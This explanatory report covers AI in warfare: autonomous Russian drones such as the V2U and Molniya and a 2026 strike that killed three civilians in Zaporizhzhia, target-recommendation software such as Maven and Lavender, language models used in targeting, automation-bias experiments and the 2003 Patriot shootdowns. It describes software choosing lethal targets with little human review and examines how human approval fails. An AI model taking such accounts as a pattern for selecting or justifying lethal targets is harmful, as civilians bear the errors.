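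Amy McAuliffe raises another doubt in Salon. She notes reports that the drones were preprogrammed, so they may not have selected their targets independently. A person selected the target if the company had seen a truck and loaded its coordinates. But if the company loaded an area and told the drones to attack whatever they found there, the software selected the targets, and the drones were "preprogrammed" only in the way any autonomous weapon is. Kokhanovskyy's account fits the second case. Those instructions would also have made the drones as dangerous to a civilian or a surrendering soldier as to anyone else.

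### The V2U

In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence published its findings on the V2U, a new Russian attack drone. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, investigators found a Chinese-built computer with a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia processor that can run neural networks. They reported that Russia was flying the drone near Sumy and that it identified and selected targets by image recognition. It had only one satellite-navigation module and probably relied on matching camera images to stored terrain data.

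Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare* (2025) describes a drone with similar equipment, including a 14-megapixel camera, a laser rangefinder and over 100 gigabytes of storage. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the Ukrainian government, said the drones had appeared several times in groups of two to six, which suggested to him that they could operate as a swarm.

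But the V2U that military intelligence examined also had a mobile-network modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company. A pilot could therefore have flown it by video wherever there was coverage, so its computer alone is not enough to establish how Russia used it.

Later examples are stronger evidence. McAuliffe writes that V2Us recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest operator control. A pilot could not have chosen these drones' targets after launch, though the drones may have been sent to fixed coordinates. McAuliffe considers the V2U capable of selecting and attacking targets without an operator.

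That capability is still difficult to connect to a particular attack. In an interview reported by Gwara Media (2026) in September, Beskrestnov said that V2Us under AI control had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. If he is right, Russia was using autonomous drones against petrol stations more than a month before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a small, fixed-wing Russian attack drone. On 3 July 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported Beskrestnov's warning that Russia had begun using an autonomous version in large numbers around the city of Zaporizhzhia.

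Three days later, a group of about six drones flew into Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. Operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The Insider reports that one drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded against the wall, close to people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

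Seven weeks later, Kramer (2026) revealed how the drone worked in a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Kramer interviewed drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. They concluded that the operators had chosen the petrol station and the software had then chosen what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks.

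They base their conclusion on several pieces of evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and nobody had detected radio signals from the group. Together, these facts rule out ordinary remote control. A pilot can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, but this should leave a spool in the wreckage. The remaining alternative is that the drones flew to fixed coordinates. Their Jetson Orin computers do not rule this out, because a drone that navigates by camera also needs a computer.

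The best evidence that the software selected targets is therefore the code. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the module was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images Russia had loaded for navigation and work out which kinds of objects, including propane tanks, the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone that only flew to coordinates would not need to recognise types of target.

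Outsiders have checked only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two unexploded drones. The reporters photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Nvidia therefore confirmed only the type of computer in two similar drones. The account of the code depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia and who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Their account is detailed and consistent, and a neutral laboratory could test it by reading the modules from the intact drones.

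The code also shows what the drone could attack, which may differ from what it targeted on this flight. This is presumably why Kramer writes "most likely" about the propane tanks. The drone missed, and it may have hit the wall before its software had locked on to anything. In that case, a navigation failure killed the three people, rather than a bad choice of target. Either way, there is no evidence that the software mistook them for a target, and no person seems to have chosen them either.

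### Full autonomy or a lesser form

Both the evidence and the label "fully autonomous" are disputed. Kramer calls the drone fully autonomous because no human made the final selection. McAuliffe calls the strike "a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" than the V2U allows, because people selected the station and the software picked only the final aim point. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone to Kramer as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

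McAuliffe's description fits best if the station was the target. A guided missile may select which part of a ship to hit without anyone saying that it selected the ship, and propane tanks could similarly be the most vulnerable part of a petrol station. But a petrol station also contains separate possible targets, such as pumps, tanks, parked cars and customers, and an operator who picks the station has not chosen among them. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at pumps as well as propane tanks.

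The two readings differ on what the drone would have done if it had drifted off course and come to a factory yard with similar tanks. If it would have attacked them, it was selecting objects by type, and the station was only the place where it was supposed to look. If it would have broken off because it was outside the station, it is more accurate to say that a human chose the target and the software chose the aim point. Investigators who can read the module may already know the search limits in the drone's settings, which would largely settle the question.

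A smaller area also gives the software fewer chances to choose wrongly, and a petrol station contains far fewer objects than several kilometres of road. This supports McAuliffe's view that the drone had less freedom than a V2U might have. The attack was still dangerous, because the operators had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Air-defence officials say Russia has also used military recruitment centres as targets for these trials. It is unclear why it chose such places.

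### Crimea, and the months since August

Ukraine has tested a similar weapon, a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's recently dismissed defence minister, told The New York Times about it at the end of July 2026. According to Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Ukraine had tested the drone in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* adds that the targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and that Fedorov said the tests had killed no civilians.

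Fedorov's statement is fairly good evidence that the tests took place, because he was in a position to know about the programme and the statement is awkward for a government whose rules call for a person to verify targets. But he is also a leading advocate of robotic warfare, and he named this drone among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. He gave no date or number of strikes. His assurance about civilians is weaker than his claim about the tests, because a drone with no link sends back no pictures and Ukrainian investigators cannot inspect a site in occupied Crimea. Meduza also reported no known deaths from the tests.

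Russia has continued to use the autonomous Molniya. A few days after the petrol station attack, the regional governor announced that Ukrainian forces had shot one down, the first confirmed interception of this version, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Beskrestnov expects Russia to extend the technology to its larger, long-range Shahed drones. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he describes the Molniya as following the Lancet, an older attack drone with some AI functions, and the V2U. That fits the gradual move towards autonomous decisions that CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes.

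An October 2026 overview in the Hindustan Times names no fatal autonomous attack after the one in Zaporizhzhia. This is only weak evidence that none has happened because, as Small Wars Journal points out, a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator log or video feed. Investigators learned about the Molniya because several fell unexploded in a city that Ukraine controls, and their code was unencrypted. If Russia encrypts the next version, investigators may see that a drone has a camera, a computer and no antenna but be unable to read its list of targets.

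Attacks by Ukraine's Hornets may be a much larger gap in the record. Nick Brown's description suggests that AI usually chooses their targets. If so, Ukraine may already have carried out far more autonomous attacks than the table's cases combined, but nobody outside the programme can count them.

### What is new, and what counts as "first"

Mines and the radar-hunting Harpy already attack with no human control at the moment of selection. A drone that responds to camera images instead of radar signals can attack many more kinds of objects than a Harpy, in places where many more civilians live. Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but an AI system might mistake the child for a soldier.

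It can also be much cheaper. The Hindustan Times gives a starting price of $249 for a Jetson Orin. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but resellers offer it widely, so a sanctioned army can add target recognition to a simple airframe. Mines have killed civilians for decades without a person choosing the victim, but the civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia are new for this kind of weapon.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The reported attack near Chasiv Yar does not contradict this, because the drones were Ukrainian and the dead were soldiers. The Libyan case does not contradict it either, because the drone was Turkish and nobody has documented a death. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported more broadly that experts believe these were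 the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Russian land mines would disprove that broader claim if mines count as autonomous weapons, as they do for the ICRC.

The earlier claims have the same problem. Small Wars Journal says that the 2024 test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat, but the 2021 articles about Libya had already reported a possible case. The Kargu-2 case in Libya may not have been the first either. The Harpy's manufacturer also calls its weapon autonomous, and the UN Panel of Experts on Libya identified a Harpy there on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2.

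## Software that proposes targets to commanders

A decision-support system at headquarters can propose a thousand targets in an hour, so it can make many mistakes in the time a drone that picks its own target makes one. An officer still gives the order, but the system influences which targets that officer sees and how strong the evidence looks.

### From raw data to a draft order

Suppose again that a rocket launcher is under the trees beside a road. A satellite has photographed it, a listening station has intercepted a radio call nearby, and a villager has reported soldiers. The three items arrive in different formats on different networks, so the software first gives each one a time and a position on a common map. This tedious work used to take up most of the day. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director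 of the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying that his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Computer vision then draws a box around the launcher, while other models transcribe the radio call and pick out names and places in the villager's report. Next, the software links items that seem to concern the same thing. If the call came from within 50 metres of the vehicle, the software may attach both to a single symbol on the map. A wrong link is hard to notice, because the officer sees a launcher supported by three pieces of evidence even if the radio was in a passing lorry.

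The software ranks possible targets by criteria such as type, threat and how soon they may move. It compares the weapons in range, proposes one and fills in a draft order with the coordinates, unit and munition. After the strike, it uses damage reports to revise the target list.

These outputs appear on the same screen, but they are different kinds of information and go wrong in different ways. The entries below are hypothetical.

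| Output on the screen | Kind | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Radio signal from this position at 14:05" | Measurement | A faulty sensor or a wrong clock |
| "Rocket launcher, 0.83" | Prediction | A decoy, a lookalike or poor light |
| "Member of an armed group, 87 out of 100" | Prediction | Habits that militants share with civilians |
| "Military facility", from a database | Stored human judgement | Changes at the site since someone made the entry |
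| "Third of 40 targets" | Recommendation | Priorities that do not fit the situation |
| "Use artillery, ready in four minutes" | Recommendation | A consideration that the software left out |
| Draft strike order | Recommendation until an officer approves it | Any of the errors above |

A software recommendation depends partly on what its designers or users told the software to favour. Suppose artillery can hit a launcher in four minutes but would also destroy the house next door, while a small drone would spare the house but needs 25 minutes. Software set to put speed first would propose the artillery. Better sensors could improve its measurements, and somebody on the ground could confirm or refute its predictions, but more data about the launcher would not settle whether artillery is the right choice.

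Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of military AI, describes these systems in the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If detection, linking and identification are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, all three are right for only about 73% of targets.

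### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Commanders now use Palantir's Maven Smart System, often just called Maven, to see the detections and act on them.

CSIS reports that Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user clicks on a target, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton,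 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Staff used to move detections between such systems by hand, which was slow, but each handover may have given another person a chance to spot a mistake.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the total later reached roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in one month of summer 2026 and that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands that October. Many users probably never choose a target, since Marines also file routine situation reports through Maven.

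Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the agency that analyses American satellite imagery, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. If a cell of 20 received 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but nobody can tell from an exercise how many civilians the same decisions would have killed in a war.

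The detector correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data reported in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). This figure measures the accuracy of the detector's labels, which analysts are supposed to review before anyone acts on them, so it doesn't mean that 40% of strikes hit the wrong target.

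Other forces are acquiring similar tools. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. Britain's ASGARD is meant to provide "rapid targeting and decision-support", according to Drone Wars' *Killing By Code*. A video on CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* page shows the US Army's Project Talon, which recommends targets for artillery.

### Maven in the war with Iran

American officials have confirmed that they used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven in a June court filing with enabling strikes on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. The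 White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

These numbers are strike totals and don't include how many of the targets Maven found. Bases and air defences can stay in place for years, so American planners had presumably listed many of them before the war. Maven may have found some targets and only proposed weapons for others. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed.

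More detailed claims come from unnamed people. Three people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that it was providing real-time targeting and prioritisation, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. Their account is plausible because the Pentagon has publicly demonstrated similar functions. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that AI has long been part of targeting and that the scale and pace in Iran appear to be new.

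On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Officials cited in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* said that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a military facility.

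Former military officials blamed humans for the strike, because people maintained the stale data. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data or for identifying deficiencies in it. But Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that investigators found Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. Both explanations can be true, since some people can fail to update a record while others skip a check because they trust the software that displays it. It is still unclear whether Maven nominated the school. Klare writes that the school had been on an AI-generated target list, according to a preliminary assessment, while The New Indian Express stresses that no reporting shows an AI system choosing it independently.

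### Language models on classified networks

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, let officers ask questions about this data in ordinary language. An officer can ask which launchers moved overnight and get a paragraph instead of 400 boxes on a map. CSIS lists tools in Maven that analyse uploaded documents, act as interactive assistants and let users build their own functions without writing code. A former technology chief for Maven says LLMs can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. An anonymous official credited LLMs with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

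Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to them, and CSIS says Claude then powered Maven's language functions. In 2026, after a dispute over contract limits, the Pentagon required its vendors to remove Claude from their work for it. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, have agreed to supply models for classified networks. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reports that Stanley's filing describes Grok as one of only four models supporting critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks.

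The filing confirms that Grok runs in Maven and that its uses there include targeting, but its role in the Iran strikes is less clear. Air Force Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Stanley called the 2,000 targets a testament to efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model" but did not explain how operators used it. CSIS and press reports name Claude as the model in Maven during the campaign. The government submitted Stanley's statement to help defeat a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power Grok's data centres, so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance.

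Officials have not confirmed some of the claims made about Claude. Military Times writes that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system accounts for weapon stocks and past performance and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for strikes. According to press reports, the military also used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026, but the reports do not describe how it was used.

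The volume of text makes summaries hard to avoid. Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day on the top-secret network, which Stanley says is equivalent to as many as 6 million pages. Reading 6 million pages a day would take 20,000 people, each reading 300 pages.

A summary can shape a decision without recommending anything. Suppose four old reports describe a compound as a barracks, and a new one mentions children in the yard. A summary that says "most sources describe a barracks" is accurate, but an officer who reads only that does not learn about the children. Similarly, if the software offers three ways to strike the compound, the officer may compare them and never consider watching it for another day. Drafted legal reasoning is a particular concern, because an LLM can write a fluent justification for a strike whether or not the strike is lawful.

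Whitworth said Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. An analyst who writes a report can tell the commander which sources conflicted and what was left out, but if no analyst took part, someone has to go back to the sources to find out.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has reportedly used software in Gaza to propose both buildings and people as targets. In 2023, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reported that a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, generated buildings and facilities to bomb "almost automatically", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. In April 2024, the magazine described a second system, Lavender. The magazine's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to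 generate targets, according to its text in Progressive Hub's *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*.

By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. Its training data also included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list held as many as 37,000 names at one point (Fortune, 2024). A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when marked people came home, often to their families.

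One source said that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. They did this even though they knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases, according to the passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). The 10% must refer to the people on the list, because if Lavender had wrongly marked 10% of all the civilians it scored, in a territory of about two million people, the list would have been several times longer than 37,000. At its longest, the list would therefore have contained about 3,700 people whom even the army's own check counted as errors.

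In April 2024, the Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Nover points out in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. The military also said that the output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The dispute is partly about wording, because a database that scores people by their resemblance to militants makes predictions. The factual disagreement is about whether Lavender scored people this way and how carefully officers checked the results.

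Israeli intelligence officers did use AI to help find targets, but the figures of 37,000 names, 10% and 20 seconds come from unnamed officers whose accounts Fortune could not verify. Six people gave first-hand accounts, which is substantial evidence, though they may not have known how other units worked or how practice changed after the early stages of the war. Microsoft confirmed in 2025 that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. This supports the general picture of large-scale data processing but provides little evidence about Lavender's accuracy.

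### What volume does to an error rate

CSIS says that the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran were a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. A tenfold increase in nominations can produce more wrong ones even if the error rate falls. If 10% of 100 nominations are wrong, there are ten wrong ones. With 1,000 nominations, a 5% error rate would produce 50 wrong ones, and the rate would have to fall to 1% to keep the number at ten.

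This comparison assumes that the software leads a force to attack more targets. If commanders would have attacked the same 1,000 targets without it, only more slowly, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% prevents 50 mistakes. The reports about Lavender suggest that software can lengthen the list. According to Fortune's summary, most people on Lavender's list were of low importance. An army whose analysts had to investigate each person by hand would probably not have investigated so many of them.

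A longer list is also likely to be less accurate, because it includes candidates with weaker evidence. If 5% of the best 1,000 nominations and 15% of the next 1,000 were wrong, doubling the list from 1,000 to 2,000 would quadruple the wrong nominations, from 50 to 200. Human reviewers remove some of them, but how many depends on how much time the reviewers have and how readily they trust the software.

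Errors can also cluster. If nobody has updated part of a database since 2016, the entry for every site there that has changed since then may be wrong, yet look as well documented as the rest. The error rate could therefore average 10% overall but reach 50% within one group of targets.

Civilian deaths do not depend only on whether the software nominates the right targets. A strike on a wrongly identified warehouse may kill no one because the building is empty, while a strike on a correctly identified militant can kill his whole family if the army waits until he is at home.

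### The defenders' case and the record on civilian harm

Defenders of these systems argue that officers make better decisions when they have more information. In 2022, the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images, so without software, often nobody would look at them. Maven also shows friendly forces, no-strike zones and civilian populations beside the target. An officer who sees a hospital and a launcher on the same screen may well avoid a mistake they would make using printouts from several terminals.

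They also argue that speed saves their own troops. In a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, and that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. Hvylya's *1,000 targets in 24 hours* cites an unnamed source who claimed that the faster planning reduced Iran's ability to strike back. The argument for speed is most convincing for a missile launcher that may fire and drive away, and much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. Spending another day checking the school in Minab would probably have done the campaign little harm.

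The available evidence does not show that AI has reduced civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase. The United States also loosened its strike rules in Somalia in 2017, which could have raised deaths by itself, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified.

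Shabibi also describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven's correct detection of the vehicle led to an attack on three civilians. Detecting more vehicles reduces mistakes only if someone can also identify the people inside them.

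The United States said Maven had assisted a series of strikes in February 2024 and later accepted that a civilian had died in them, according to Drone Wars. One acknowledged death is little evidence of the rate of harm, and it does not show what Maven contributed to the mistake.

A fair test would compare civilian harm per strike with and without the software, for similar targets in similar places. That requires a record of which strikes used the software, and the United States may not be keeping one, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. The Pentagon has also cut staff who might have done this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing and closed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to a Brennan Center report cited in SoylentNews' repost. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises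 Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans more automated targeting.

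## What a human approver can and cannot catch

Armed forces that use targeting software respond to worries about its mistakes by saying that a person approves every strike. Admiral Cooper said this about the war with Iran, and the Israeli military said something similar about Gaza. The protection this gives depends on what the approver can find out and do before the weapon arrives.

If the software mistakes a bakery for a weapons store, an officer needs information from outside the software to stop the strike, such as a new photograph or a call to somebody who knows the street. A summary from the same program will probably repeat the mistake. The officer also needs time to examine this information and the skill to interpret it, which includes knowing how the software tends to go wrong. They need the authority to refuse, as Stanislav Petrov did when he judged a Soviet missile warning to be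 false in 1983. An officer who must justify refusals but not approvals has less authority in practice than under the rules. Somebody must also still be able to stop the system, because a refusal has no effect once a drone without a radio link is in the air.

### How many errors get through

Suppose the software gets a share e of its nominations wrong and the approver catches a share c of those errors. The share of all nominations that are wrong but still approved is then e(1 − c). With 1,000 nominations and an error rate of 10%, 100 are wrong. The table shows how many of those would still be approved. The times are calculated, but the shares caught are invented.

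| Time per case | Total time for 1,000 cases | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 10% | 90 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 50% | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 80% | 20 |

Whitworth gave a rate of 1,000 nominations an hour for Maven. To keep up, a headquarters would need six people working without a break if each case took 20 seconds, and 167 if each took ten minutes.

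People check reliable machines less carefully, which offsets part of the gain from better software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found people relied too heavily on automation more often when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts the software's error rate from 10% to 4%, but the approvers relax and catch only 10% of its errors instead of 60%. The share of recommendations that are wrong and still approved then falls only from 4% to 3.6%.

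More time does not help an approver catch every error. The database entry for the school in Minab still described a military site, so an officer could have read it for ten minutes without learning that the site was a school. Approvers also can't assess what the software leaves out. War on the Rocks (2026), a defence commentary site, describes a "triage trap" in which software filters out competing possibilities and presents a single "best" target. The commander can reject that target but cannot know what the alternatives were.

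Approving targets one at a time also does not limit the total destruction. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. Even if an officer judged every target correctly, the army would destroy far more than before, and each strike could also cause as much civilian harm as the law allows.

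### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

The largest experiment in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

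People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer. That chance peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

But switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would give 2.5. The experiment described some of its advisers as having "undergone extensive testing", and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow such an adviser. The 25% therefore measures reliance on the AI, only part of which is automation bias.

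Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

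*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. They built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

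This finding usefully corrects the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever the computer suggests, but a lower approval rate does not show that people caught more mistakes. If officers refuse a fifth of the software's nominations, correct or not, they prevent a fifth of the wrong strikes, but the share of wrong targets among those they approve stays the same. Participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study.

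Australian researchers asked participants in simulated battlefield scenes to shoot or hold fire, with or without AI labels on the objects in view (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). In simple situations, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect. The labels may matter more to an officer at headquarters, who usually can't see the target directly.

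All these results come from people who knew they were in a study and that nobody would die. In the aircraft experiments, participants judged ten aircraft, which is weak evidence of how carefully someone would check the 800th nomination of a shift. About half the advice they received was wrong. A working system would be right more often, which would give its users more reason to stop checking. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an officer at headquarters usually sees the machine's nomination first. The West Point study could not measure errors of omission, and its cadets had no commander waiting for them to finish.

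The reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets suggest that practice in war can be much worse. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders made the main decision about errors, and an experiment on individual operators would not detect that decision.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

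The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, although people were supervising it. The first, on 22 March 2003, was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading directly for the battery. The crew fired and killed both airmen aboard.

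The crew lacked most of what it needed to give a useful approval. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and did not have the fullest available picture of the airspace. They checked whether the aircraft was friendly by sending the electronic challenge that allied aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado's transponder did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed without a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of challenge.

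This check was less independent than it must have seemed, because the computer had already treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The other signs were also weak, because the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

According to the British summary, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer was likely to reclassify it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and given them little practice at recognising false alarms. American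 investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) recounts. More people were involved this time, and operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report reposted by the AI Incident Database.

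American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, still called the system's missile defence a "substantial success", SpaceNews reported. The nine interceptions matter because a crew that waits for more information may die if the missile is real.

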